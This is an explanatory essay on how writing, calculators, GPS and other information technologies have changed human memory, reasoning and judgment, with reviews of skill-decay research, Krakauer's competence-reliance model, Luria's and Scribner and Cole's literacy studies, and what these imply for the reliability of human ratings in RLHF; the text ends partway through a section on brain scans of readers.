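# How past information technologies changed human memory, reasoning and judgment, and what the record implies for AI alignment

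## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People have used tools to store, find and work out information for some five thousand years, beginning with writing. Television, pocket calculators, search engines, satellite navigation (GPS), smartphones and social media followed in the last hundred years. Critics of each warned that it would weaken memory, attention or judgment, and defenders often promised that it would free the mind for better things. Psychologists, economists and education researchers have since tested some of these predictions, with methods that vary widely in strength. Their results matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies train and check AI systems against human ratings. If a technology can change how people remember, reason or judge, AI systems might change the people whose ratings are used to correct them.

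Developers usually build human ratings into a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then show people different answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds until its answers score well on the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that forty contractors labeled the data when OpenAI applied the method to its model GPT-3. The main evaluation of the finished models also consisted of labelers' ratings.

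Other AI systems now do much of this rating, because a comparison costs a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a machine. But Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people still have to supply the benchmarks and correct answers that automated evaluation relies on. All of this works best if human judgment is a fixed standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that preferences change, and that AI systems may influence them. How much this should worry anyone who works on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want) depends partly on how often information technologies have permanently changed their users.

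### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a city plans a rail line and its engineers estimate the cost at £4 billion. They could go through the plan for what might go wrong. They could also set the plan aside and look up what happened to earlier rail lines. Those earlier lines are the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to compare with the new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them, and it serves as a starting estimate for the new case. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), about half of the rail projects in the reference class overran their cost estimates by more than 40 percent. Investors who accept an even chance of an overrun should add £1.6 billion to the engineers' estimate. Those who want only a one-in-ten chance should add £2.7 billion.

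Planners call this reference class forecasting. They first choose the class, then establish the spread of outcomes within it, then compare the new case with that spread (*From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, 2013). The last step in the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) is to ask whether the project is riskier or safer than its class. This order guards against wishful thinking, since almost every planner can find reasons why their project is special.

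For the human mind, the reference class consists of earlier information technologies, and the outcome is a lasting change in the people who used them. Forecasters here have fewer past cases to draw on than rail planners do. The method needs enough cases for meaningful statistics, and only a handful of information technologies have spread as widely as television did. With six cases in the class, changing the verdict on one moves the base rate by 17 percentage points. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that a forecast from precedent can also miss an outcome that lies outside all precedent. People who deny that AI belongs in the same class as the calculator have roughly this fear.

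### With the tool and without it

Most of these technologies encourage cognitive offloading, which means using an object or device to reduce the mental work of a task, such as setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives a broader definition, which later researchers quote, that also includes bodily movements such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Television doesn't fit the term well because viewers don't hand a task over to it. Worries about television concern how long people watch and what they watch.

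A driver who has followed a phone's directions around a city for two years reaches an unfamiliar address quickly and with few wrong turns when she uses the phone. This is her assisted performance. Her unaided ability is how well she finds the way without it. Assisted performance can rise while unaided ability falls, holds steady or also rises, so measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other.

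The distinction predates the smartphone. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) separated changes that occur only while a person works with a tool from more general, longer-lasting changes. In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) called the two units of study the "person-solo" and the "person-plus", the latter meaning the person together with a notebook, calculator or colleagues. Perkins thought that schools and psychologists focused too much on the person-solo. He questioned why it should matter where a fact is stored if a student can find it in a well-kept notebook about as easily as in memory.

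This is a fair answer for the driver as long as the phone is charged, though Perkins granted that a notebook and a memory are never exact substitutes. It is a worse answer for someone whose job is to check the tool. A rater who relies on AI to judge an AI system's answers may repeat the AI's mistakes, in which case the rating adds nothing.

Researchers do not always separate the two measurements. *The Wrong Test* (2026), an essay on how to measure learning, cites a count from Deng and colleagues' review of studies of ChatGPT in education. Of the 51 studies behind the review's estimate of student performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether students could, and only nine clearly ruled it out. In the other 42, a high score may reflect ChatGPT's ability rather than the student's.

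### Four things that might change

"Weakening the mind" can mean several different things, and writers on the subject often offer evidence for one as if it settled another.

The narrowest change is the loss of a specific skill, such as long division, spelling or finding the way across town. A change in a skill is lasting if people still do worse, or better, than a comparison group on an unaided test months after the tool has gone. An adult who struggles with long division for ten minutes and then recovers it was only out of practice. A lasting change can also occur when a generation never acquires a skill. No individual loses anything, but thirty-year-olds today can do less unaided than thirty-year-olds could before the tool arrived.

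Claims about a general ability, such as reasoning or sustained attention, are much bolder. If heavy calculator users did worse at arithmetic and nothing else, only that skill would have weakened. To show a change in reasoning, a researcher would have to find a difference on several unrelated tests, including tests of tasks the tool doesn't perform, and find it again much later or across a whole generation. The most alarming claims about technology tend to be about general abilities, and few study designs can support them.

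People's knowledge of their own limits, part of what psychologists call metacognition, can change even if their skills don't. For example, someone might come to mistake what a search engine can find for what they know. Researchers measure this by asking people to predict how they will score without the tool, then comparing the prediction with the result. People normally correct such errors once they see how they did, so the change counts as lasting only if the gap remains after they have stopped using the tool and had a fair chance to learn from their results.

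Opinions and standards of judgment are the hardest to measure, and they matter most for RLHF. A standard of judgment is the set of criteria people use to decide whether an answer is good, honest or harmful. Neither opinions nor standards have an answer key, so the best a researcher can do is give people the same item again later. Judgment drift is a change over time in how people rate the same item.

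Ratings vary even without a lasting change in the rater's standards. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's routine greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the rater's state shifts during the work and distorts the labels, which could look like drift but might be gone by the next morning. To count as a lasting change of standards, a shift would have to go in one direction across many items and raters, exceed the ordinary variation, and persist for months after people stopped using the technology. A stable difference between generations would also count. The data to test for either seldom exist because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same output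 twice.

### How large is an effect?

One researcher scores memory out of 20 words and another scores navigation in wrong turns. To compare them, statisticians divide the difference between two groups by the spread of scores within the groups. The result is a standardized effect, written *d*:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If one group averages 52 points, the other 50, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 10, then *d* is 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group outscores 58 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. At a *d* of 0.5 the figure is 69 percent, and at 0.8 it is 79 percent. Psychologists conventionally call these three values small, medium and large. A small effect can still matter when it reaches everyone. If a whole generation's scores fell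 by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people below the score that once marked off the bottom 2.3 percent would grow to about 3.6 percent.

Small effects are also easy to miss, or to see where none exist. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 565 empirical studies, most with around 100 participants. With two groups of fifty, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 in either direction, so a true effect of 0.2 could be measured as anything from −0.2 to 0.6. The review was also designed to collect evidence of harm, so it is a poor guide to the balance of good and bad effects, though it is useful for seeing how researchers in this field work.

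An effect size (*d*) does not show when the effect was measured. A *d* of 0.3 might describe people one minute or ten years after a tool disappears, and only the study design shows which.

### What each kind of study can show

Laboratory experiments can show that a tool caused a change, but they reveal little about long-term effects. The experimenter assigns the tool at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) used the design best suited to a question about unaided ability. Its 137 participants planned routes on paper maps. During training, some could mark the map with a pen as they planned, while others had to plan in their heads. Each participant then did one round under the training conditions and another with the conditions reversed, so those who had trained with the pen lost it and the others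 gained it. Experiments that take an aid away are rare in research on offloading, and the exposure is short.

People may perform worse after an aid disappears without having lost an ability. *Let it go*, a study of people who lose reminders they had come to trust, lists several possible reasons. They may have put less effort into memorizing because they expected help, they may have tied their recall to the reminder, or the surprise of losing it may have unsettled them.

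Classroom trials run longer than laboratory experiments, often for weeks or a school year, and deal with skills that people need outside the laboratory. Whether they measure lasting change depends almost entirely on the final test, which students must take without the tool. A second test some months later gives stronger evidence. Teachers also tend to change their lessons when a new device arrives, so a trial of calculators can easily become a trial of calculators plus a new way of teaching arithmetic.

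Correlational studies compare heavy and light users of a technology. They can include thousands of people and cover years of real use, but researchers do not assign that use at random. Žnidarič and colleagues describe how lower parental education is associated with both more screen time and lower cognitive scores in children, so screen time and scores would be correlated even if screens had no effect. The outcome can also influence the use, as when parents give more screen time to a child who already has trouble paying attention. Researchers can adjust for the background factors they have measured, and they can follow the same people over years to see which came first. But about three quarters of the studies in the review measured people only once, so they cannot show that a change lasted.

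A natural experiment compares people who got a technology at different times for accidental reasons. Imagine that television reached one valley in 1955 and the next in 1960 because of where the hills lay. Children in the two valleys then differ in early viewing for a reason unrelated to their parents. Such comparisons can span a decade or a generation, far longer than an experimenter could arrange, which makes them the best available evidence on lasting change in general abilities. They are reliable only if the timing really was accidental. If broadcasters built first in growing, prosperous towns, the results also reflect the effects of prosperity. The comparison also measures the effect of television arriving in a place, where some households watched all evening and others never did, and researchers have to rely on whatever tests the schools or the army gave at the time.

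Randomized field trials test causes in daily life, typically by paying a randomly chosen group of users to give up an app or a phone for a few weeks. They are poorly suited to studying lasting change, however, because they measure what happens when people stop using a technology after years of use, rather than the effect of taking it up. If scores improve during the break, the technology was probably lowering them, and the damage was at least partly reversible. If scores don't change, either there was no damage or the break was too short to undo it. To tell which, researchers also need to study people who never had the technology or who got it late.

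## Theories of why a tool might weaken, spare or build a skill

Most warnings about calculators and satellite navigation assume that skills fade through disuse, because people stop practicing a task when a device does it for them. Some philosophers reply that a person and a tool form a single system, so a drop in unaided ability need not be a loss. Worries about television rest mostly on displacement, the idea that a medium affects people by crowding out other activities. These accounts lead researchers to expect different results, and partly to measure different things. A mathematical model from July 2026 also predicts that two people with the same tool can end up with opposite levels of skill.

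### Disuse

In 1914 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a "law of disuse", by which memories decay unless people use them. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles to estimate how fast unused skills decay. In the typical study, adults learned a task, took a test and took it again after a period without practice. They lost almost nothing on the day of training, but after more than a year the average person did worse than about 92 percent of people had right after training (*d* = −1.4).

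The loss does not grow steadily between those two points. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reprints the detailed results. The loss is about 1.0 within the first week, 1.5 in the second, only 0.65 between one and three months, and 1.27 (not quite 1.4) beyond a year, a figure based on three results covering 275 people. Skills don't recover by themselves in the second month, so the likeliest explanation is that researchers who waited two months had chosen different tasks from those who waited two weeks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, covering 111 results, puts the average loss at a much smaller 0.38 and finds no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

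Tatel found a steadier decline in a larger collection of 1,281 results from 425 sources, all on skills with a physical component. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), reports that people lost half of what they gained in training after about six and a half months for accuracy and thirteen months for speed. Still, the length of the gap accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation among Tatel's accuracy results. The kind of task and how people learned it probably matter a great deal.

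These findings apply only indirectly to calculators. Arthur and colleagues left out studies of children, and 88 percent of their results came from laboratories. They also included only studies in which people stopped practicing altogether, whereas people who own calculators still add small sums in their heads. However, the average loss was larger for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems, than for physical ones (1.15 compared with 0.75), which is worrying for tools that take over mental work.

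Another of their comparisons raises the question of what "loss" means. People had lost 0.94 on average when they took the second test under the same conditions as the first, and 2.07 when the conditions differed. The second average comes from only four results, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but if the skill had simply decayed, the loss should be the same in both cases.

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork built this point into their 1992 "new theory of disuse", which Lang, Craske and Bjork (1999) summarize in *Implications of a New Theory of Disuse*. In the theory, every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well someone has learned a thing, and the Bjorks assume that it never declines. Retrieval strength is how easily the thing comes to mind now, and it alone determines whether a person can recall it. Retrieval strength falls as people learn and recall competing things, which is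 why learning a new phone number makes the old one harder to recall. It falls more slowly, and recovers faster, when storage strength is high. For example, a person may be unable to recall the address of their childhood home and yet relearn it much faster than they would learn a stranger's (Bjork Lab, *Research*).

Some learning appears to last for decades without practice. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of two of its own co-authors. Richard Atkinson had memorized lists of adjectives in 1954 to run the experiments for his dissertation. Sixty-seven years later he relearned some of the words in their original order and others in a scrambled order, without noticing that any came from the dissertation. He averaged 2.9 correct answers per round for the original order and 1.6 for the scrambled one. Denis Cousineau had spent 74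 hours in the late 1990s learning to pick out unfamiliar shapes on a screen. After 22 years without practice, his average speed was about what it had been in his twelfth session. Maxcey and colleagues call the word-list result anecdotal, which is fair for an experiment on one man. Nobody can show that storage strength never declines, because tests can't distinguish a memory they fail to reach from one that is gone.

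This distinction affects what we should expect after a skill goes unused. An adult who is out of practice at long division and a child who never learned it may do equally badly on a surprise test, but only the adult should recover within a few sessions. A researcher couldn't distinguish the two cases with a single unaided test, and would have to teach both people long division and compare how long they took.

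### The extended mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should call it thinking when part of it happens outside. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that the unaided person is the right thing to test. Its best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because he uses his notebook as she uses her memory.

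They take a more ordinary example from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can turn a shape by 90 degrees with a button in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, but take about 1,000 milliseconds to turn it in their heads. They therefore press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place.

On this view, a low score without the tool is not evidence of damage. Clark and Chalmers compare taking the tool away to removing part of the brain, which would also lower performance. The relevant test is how well the person manages in ordinary life, where the tool is usually available but sometimes breaks.

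Clark and Chalmers think a tool must be reliably available to count as part of the mind. One objection is that a brain goes everywhere with its owner and a calculator doesn't. They concede that this has some force, and that the portable core of a person's abilities is worth studying for its own sake. But brains are also unavailable at times, such as when people are asleep or drunk. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers imagined people who always carried a pocket calculator, as anyone with a phone now does.

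Not every tool qualifies as part of the mind. Otto's notebook meets four conditions: it is always with him, he can consult it easily, he automatically trusts what he reads there, and he put the information in himself after accepting it as true. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary, and they expect the internet to fail several of them for most people. Automatic trust is a problem for anyone who rates AI answers with an AI assistant's help, because a rater who trusts the assistant automatically has stopped checking. The argument gives a reason not to mind if unaided ability falls, but no way to predict whether it will.

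### Displacement

The effect of a new medium is the value of the new activity minus the value of the one it replaces, multiplied by the time that moves from one to the other. If a child who starts watching television for two hours every evening used to spend that time reading, the child loses two hours of reading practice a day. If the child used to stare out of the window, the child may lose nothing, and a program with a rich vocabulary could even help.

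Displacement can explain how a technology might weaken a skill that it never performs. Displacement often leads to disuse, as when a child gives up reading for television and loses reading skill through lack of practice.

The displacement account predicts that the same technology will help some households and harm others, depending on what they did before, and that taking it away will help only if people return to something better. Someone who deletes a social media app and watches videos instead may gain nothing. The account can explain almost any result after the fact, so to test it, researchers have to record how people spent their time before the technology arrived and say in advance who should gain and who should lose.

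### Krakauer's model of competence and reliance

None of these three accounts covers tools that seem to teach their users. Children who train on an abacus, for example, learn to calculate on an imagined one. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) calls a tool complementary if the user gains a skill from it and keeps that skill after the tool is gone, and competitive if the user becomes more dependent on it and less able without it. Krakauer tries to explain both outcomes with two equations.

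The equations track two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Competence, written *c* here, is unaided ability. Reliance, *x*, is the share of the steps in a task that the person hands to the tool. Competence changes like this:

change in *c* = r(1 − *x*)(τ − *c*) − μ*xc*

In the first part, people learn from the share of steps they do themselves, 1 − *x*, at a rate r, and they learn more slowly as their competence approaches a ceiling, τ. In the second part, handing over steps reduces the competence they already have, at a rate μ.

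Reliance has its own equation:

change in *x* = βaσ(1 − *x*) − [α(1 − a) + ε]*x*

Here a is the availability of the tool, from never (0) to always (1), and β is how strongly availability draws people to it. The symbol σ stands for temptation, which falls as competence rises. With Krakauer's settings, temptation is about 0.03 at a competence of 0.8, 0.5 at a competence of 0.5, and 0.97 at a competence of 0.2. So skilled people mostly ignore the tool, while unskilled people use it whenever they can. The second part of the equation covers people giving up the tool, which they do more often when it is unavailable (α) and occasionally for no particular reason (ε).

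Krakauer calls the ceiling τ transparency, meaning the share of a tool's workings that a user can rebuild in their own mind. A map is highly transparent because its user can learn the layout of the city from it. Satellite navigation gives instructions without showing how it calculated them, so Krakauer gives it a low τ.

### Why two people with the same tool can end up apart

Low competence increases the temptation to use the tool, which increases reliance and reduces practice, and so lowers competence further. The loop also runs in the other direction, with high competence leading to less reliance and more practice. For a fully transparent tool with an availability of 0.6, the model has two stable states. In one, competence is about 0.99 and the person hands over 1 percent of the steps. In the other, competence is about 0.19 and the person hands over 78 percent. A third equilibrium, at a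 competence of about 0.67 and a reliance of 29 percent, is unstable, so any small change moves the person toward one of the other two.

Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, start on either side of that point. They have the same access to the tool, and each already uses it as much as the model predicts for someone of their ability. Anna starts with a competence of 0.75 and hands over about 15 percent of the steps. She gains competence at a rate of 0.21 and loses it at 0.13, so she improves, and as she improves she relies on the tool less. Ben starts at 0.60 and hands over about 45 percent. He gains at 0.22 and loses at 0.33, so he gets worse and relies on the tool more. Anna ends with a competence of 0.99 and Ben with 0.19.

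As the tool becomes steadily easier to get, Anna stays in the upper state until availability reaches about 0.87. Beyond that, the upper state no longer exists, and her competence collapses. Putting availability back to 0.8 or even 0.6 doesn't restore it. At her new, low level of skill she is so tempted by the tool that at 0.6 she still does only 22 percent of the steps herself, too few to rebuild what she lost. Availability has to fall to about 0.38 before she does roughly half of them. Her competence then rises far enough to weaken the temptation, and the loop begins to rebuild her skill. Physicists call this kind of lag hysteresis, and here it means that she recovers only when availability is far below the level at which her competence collapsed.

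Krakauer applies this to schools. Someone who learned arithmetic before getting a calculator starts with high skill and can keep it even with a lot of access, whereas the skill of someone who gets the calculator first starts near zero and collapses once availability passes about 0.38. Krakauer expects the same collapse in a generation that gets AI before learning to do the work, and recommends teaching programming before students use coding agents.

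The model also covers the choice of goals. If a person is unsure what to aim for and the tool is better at working it out, the tool takes over the choice, and the person cannot take it back because the tool is too large to understand. This would be a serious problem for alignment, where people are supposed to supply the goals. But the result depends on Krakauer's assumption that whichever of the two would finish the task sooner sets its goal, and people often keep decisions that a machine could make faster.

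### How well the evidence supports the model

The thresholds of 0.38 and 0.87 come from assumed settings rather than measurements. Krakauer chose values such as a learning speed of 1.0 and a loss speed of 1.2 to illustrate how the equations behave. Availability has no unit either, so nobody can say whether a student with a phone in her bag is at 0.4 or 0.9.

Krakauer calls the speed of loss the best measured of the parameters and fits curves to the results that Arthur and colleagues collected. The curves imply that people lose half of a cognitive skill in 48 days and half of a physical one in 106. The data can't support half-lives this exact. Arthur and colleagues had wanted to fit such curves but decided against it because their results were too unevenly distributed for the statistics. They also reported the difference between cognitive and physical tasks only as an average over all gaps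 in practice, from hours to years.

The treatment of opaque tools is weaker still. Krakauer concludes that satellite navigation erodes even an expert navigator's skill, and cites a study in which heavier GPS users lost more spatial memory over three years. But in the simulation, nobody can start with more competence than the tool's transparency, which Krakauer estimates at 0.25. An expert with a competence of 0.9 therefore starts at 0.25, so the simulation removes most of her skill before she uses the tool. Dropping that rule wouldn't help much. When competence is above the ceiling, the learning term in the first equation becomes negative, so an expert who switches the device off and finds her own way gets worse by practicing. The model covers only people who learn through the tool, so it poorly describes someone who learned to navigate years before she bought one.

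Krakauer acknowledges estimating where tools belong on the map of competitive and complementary tools, because data are lacking. A language model appears on the map twice, once as building skill when the user reconstructs and checks its answers, and once as eroding skill when the user simply accepts them. This distinction is plausible, but it results from assigning the tool a size of 200 units in one case and 500 million in the other.

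The paper also rates seven of its ten claims as strongly supported. One is that prior learning sets how much access a person can tolerate, but the evidence comes from airline pilots, GPS users and abacus experts, who differ in so many ways that prior learning is only one possible explanation. The paper grades its central claim, that two stable states exist, as "moderate" because the evidence is indirect: pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so use the autopilot more. Krakauer acknowledges that no study has measured competence, reliance and availability together.

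The model also conflicts with the Bjorks' theory. Krakauer suggests that a skill with low retrieval strength and high storage strength could revive once the tool is gone, but the equations represent competence with a single number. In the model, a lapsed expert and a beginner who both stand at 0.19, with the same reliance, therefore follow the same course from then on. According to the Bjorks' theory, the expert should recover much faster. A relearning test of the kind described above would show which prediction is right.

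Two further experiments could refute the model's main claim. In one, one group of children would get arithmetic lessons first and calculators second, while another group would get the same lessons and calculators in the opposite order. Both groups would then have equal access to calculators for a year or more. Krakauer predicts a lasting gap between the groups' scores on tests taken without calculators. If the scores converged, a defender of the model could still say that access had been too high or too low for the order to matter, so the experimenters would need to repeat the comparison at several levels of access.

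The results of the other experiment would be harder to explain away. Researchers would give the same people more and more access to a tool until their unaided scores collapsed, then reduce access by the same steps. If the scores recovered at about the level of access where they had fallen, there would be only one stable state at each level, and the model would be wrong about that skill. The researchers would have to wait at every step until the scores stopped changing. Skills take time to rebuild, so in a hurried experiment the scores would recover only at a lower level of access than where they fell, even if Krakauer were mistaken.

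## Writing: comparisons of people with and without literacy

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who shows his inventions to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that Theuth is too fond of his own invention to judge it. He predicts that people who learn to write will become forgetful, because they will trust the marks on the page and stop exercising their memories. He also predicts that they will hear of many things without learning them, and so have "the show of wisdom without the reality".

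The first prediction is about disuse and unaided ability. The second, that readers will mistake what is in their books for what they know, is about metacognition.

Comparing the memories of people who can and cannot read is a simple way to test the first prediction. Psychologists asked 20 illiterate adults and 20 similar literate adults to repeat sequences in order. The literate group did better at repeating a sequence straight away, especially a verbal one, and the two groups were about equally good at retaining sequences in the longer term. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of memory in the literate group. Still, the one clear difference was the opposite of what Thamus predicted. None of the comparisons described here tested the second prediction.

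### Oral poets and trained memories

The best evidence for Thamus's view comes from people who performed feats of memory that few literate people could match. In the 1930s the classicist Milman Parry and his assistant Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia, many of whom could not read. One of them, Avdo Međedović, dictated a poem of more than 12,000 lines.

Lord's book *The Singer of Tales* (1960) explains how the singers performed without memorizing a text. A singer spent years learning stock phrases that fit the meter and stock scenes, such as the arming of a hero, and used them to compose the song anew at each performance. The recordings show that singers changed a song each time, though they often insisted that they repeated it word for word. Lord believed the tradition died when singers came to think of a song as a fixed set of words, which they could learn from a printed songbook.

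The loss was lasting, because later generations never learned to compose verse at speed. But only a small number of specialists had this skill. Parry and Lord did not test whether the singers remembered faces, errands or debts better than their literate neighbors, so the recordings provide little evidence about memory in general. Yugoslav villages also changed in other ways during those decades, so writing may not have been the only cause of the loss.

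Literate people also trained their memories. Greek and Roman orators learned to imagine a building, place a vivid image for each point of a speech in a separate room, and mentally walk through the rooms as they spoke. Frances Yates's *The Art of Memory* (1966) follows this technique from antiquity to the seventeenth century, and Mary Carruthers's *The Book of Memory* (1990) describes how highly medieval scholars valued a trained memory, even though they spent their lives among books. Many of the most learned people kept practicing for some two thousand years, perhaps because books were scarce and hard to search, although Thamus had assumed that people who could write would stop.

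Most educated people have since given up the technique, but anyone can still learn it, and competitors in memory contests do. Historians cannot show what happened to everyone else's memory. Their sources come from a learned minority who wrote about memory because they prized it, and no one tested the memory of ordinary people in the Middle Ages.

### Did writing change how people reason?

By the twentieth century many scholars no longer shared Plato's worry about writing and instead believed that it had given rise to logic. *Rethinking the Goody Myth* (Cole and Cole, 2006) traces the best-known version of this view to a 1963 essay by the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt. Goody and Watt argued that people in a society without writing pass on their culture through a long chain of conversations and forget whatever no longer matters, so their picture of the past keeps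 changing to suit the present. They thought the spread of the alphabet in Athens in the sixth and fifth centuries BC had important effects on how people thought and lived.

The classicist Eric Havelock saw the alphabet as the basis of a new and more powerful kind of thinking. Walter Ong, a historian of ideas, argued that print, by laying words out in space, helped people see themselves as individuals apart from their group. These ideas also reached policy. In 1965, the head of UNESCO called for faster literacy programs to overcome deep psychological differences between oral and literate thought.

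The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had already collected what looked like the evidence. In the early 1930s he led expeditions to villages in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, and gave the same problems to illiterate villagers and to people with some literacy training. Some of the problems were syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two statements. In one, people were told that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. They were then asked what color the bears there are. Many of the illiterate villagers refused to draw the conclusion, typically replying that they had never been there and could talk only about what they had seen.

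In another task, Luria showed people a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which did not belong. Someone who thinks in categories removes the log, because the other three are tools. Villagers tended to keep it, saying that a saw and a hatchet are no use without wood. People with even a little schooling more often grouped the objects by category.

Luria concluded that such changes alter the structure of thinking as well as its content. But literacy was only one of the changes. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria recalls that the peasants had grown cotton for landowners on whom their villages wholly depended, until the Revolution dissolved the old class structure and brought village schools and new kinds of economic activity. Cole and Cole describe the comparison as one between illiterate herders and literate workers on newly collectivized farms. Those workers had also learned to plan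 with strangers and follow instructions from officials, and any of this might have made them readier to reason about a place they had never seen.

It is also unclear whether the villagers could not draw the conclusion or did not see why they should. A man who declines to make claims about bears he hasn't seen may be following a sensible rule about testimony. Later researchers got similar answers to syllogisms in other parts of the world and still disagreed about what the answers meant.

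### Literacy without school among the Vai

In most places children learn to read at school, so researchers who compare readers with nonreaders are also comparing people who went to school with people who did not. The Vai of Liberia were an exception. They had invented a script for their own language about 150 years before the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole arrived in the 1970s, and they passed it on without schools or professional teachers. Between 20 and 25 percent of Vai men could read and write it. They used it for letters, business ledgers and lists of who gave what at funerals.

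*Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports results from questionnaires and tests with more than 700 Vai adults. Schooled Liberians had earlier outperformed unschooled ones on some of the tests. Other tests were sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those other psychologists had used to argue that literacy produces abstract thought. Adults with more years of school did better, but men who could read only the Vai script did not do significantly better on any of these measures than people who could not read at all.

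Scribner and Cole then tested a narrower idea, that learning to read makes people better at analyzing language. They asked people to define words, explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence and reason from the evidence in a syllogism. Readers of the script had a small advantage on some tasks, such as explaining the grammatical error. However, people who did well on one task were hardly more likely to do well on another, which suggests that literacy had not improved a single underlying ability.

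After a year with few results, the researchers changed their approach. They observed how Vai readers used the script, identified the skills this required, and designed tests of those skills.

The Vai script was most commonly used for writing letters. A letter writer cannot point at things or see that the reader is confused, so the words must contain all the necessary information. Scribner and Cole taught people a simple board game in which two players race counters over colored stripes, then took the board away and asked them to explain the game to someone who had never seen it. They also asked them to dictate the explanation as a letter. Men who knew the script gave far more of the necessary information in both cases. They nearly always began by saying what kind of thing they were about to describe, as a Vai letter does. One farmer explained that a writer must first make the reader understand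 that he is being informed of something.

The second test came from watching men struggle to read. Vai script has a character for each syllable, but it does not mark tone, which changes the meaning of a word, and it leaves no spaces between words. Readers therefore say a string of syllables aloud in several ways until they recognize a phrase. Scribner and Cole played participants recordings of Vai sentences broken up by pauses, and asked them to repeat each sentence and answer a question about it. Readers had no advantage when the pauses fell between words, but when the pauses fell between syllables, advanced readers did better than everyone else, including people who had been reading for fewer years.

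Nobody assigned the script at random, so the men who learned it may have been cleverer or more ambitious to begin with. If so, they should have scored higher on sorting and reasoning even if the script did nothing, which makes the null results more convincing. The positive results would be less convincing, but practice with the script can explain why the men's advantage with syllables disappeared with whole words, and general ability can't easily explain that.

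These results make Luria's easier to interpret. Schooling, rather than literacy alone, was associated with higher scores on the sorting and reasoning tasks. Scribner and Cole suggest that this is because school gives people much practice in treating each problem as an example of a general type. Luria's question about bears in a place nobody present had visited is more like a classroom exercise than a question a neighbor would ask.

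### What was left of the larger claims

The Vai results count heavily against the strong version of the theory, in which learning to read changes a person's reasoning wherever and however they learn, because Vai readers didn't show the abstract thought it predicts. The results count less against Goody. Cole and Cole show that he denied from the start that writing acts alone, and later listed things that can blunt its effects, such as priests or officials who keep books secret to protect their power. In a book Goody edited, the anthropologist Kathleen Gough used India and China to dispute the idea that literacy always makes people more democratic or more skeptical of authority, and Goody accepted the correction. Sorting tasks and syllogisms don't test Ong's claim about the sense of self.

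The evidence is also consistent with the claim that written records let societies keep accounts, compare laws and build up a science over centuries. All of this could happen even if writing didn't change how well a reader reasons without books, and it would be a large gain in what people can do with writing. Scribner and Cole warn against using this kind of history to draw conclusions about how an individual mind develops.

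The Vai also used their script for fairly few purposes. Scribner and Cole expected that people who read and write for many purposes would develop skills that carry over more widely, but their data could not test this. *Does reading make you smarter* argues that researchers treated the most extreme interpretation of the Vai results as settled, and that this stifled research on the effects of reading in societies full of books. The criticism is fair, because a man who exchanges a few letters a month is a poor guide to someone who has read a thousand novels and newspapers, and who has probably gained a larger vocabulary and more general knowledge from them.

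### The brains of readers

Researchers have also used brain scans to look for gains and losses. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Ten were illiterate, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. Those who learned as adults let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, as the Vai had let Scribner and Cole do.

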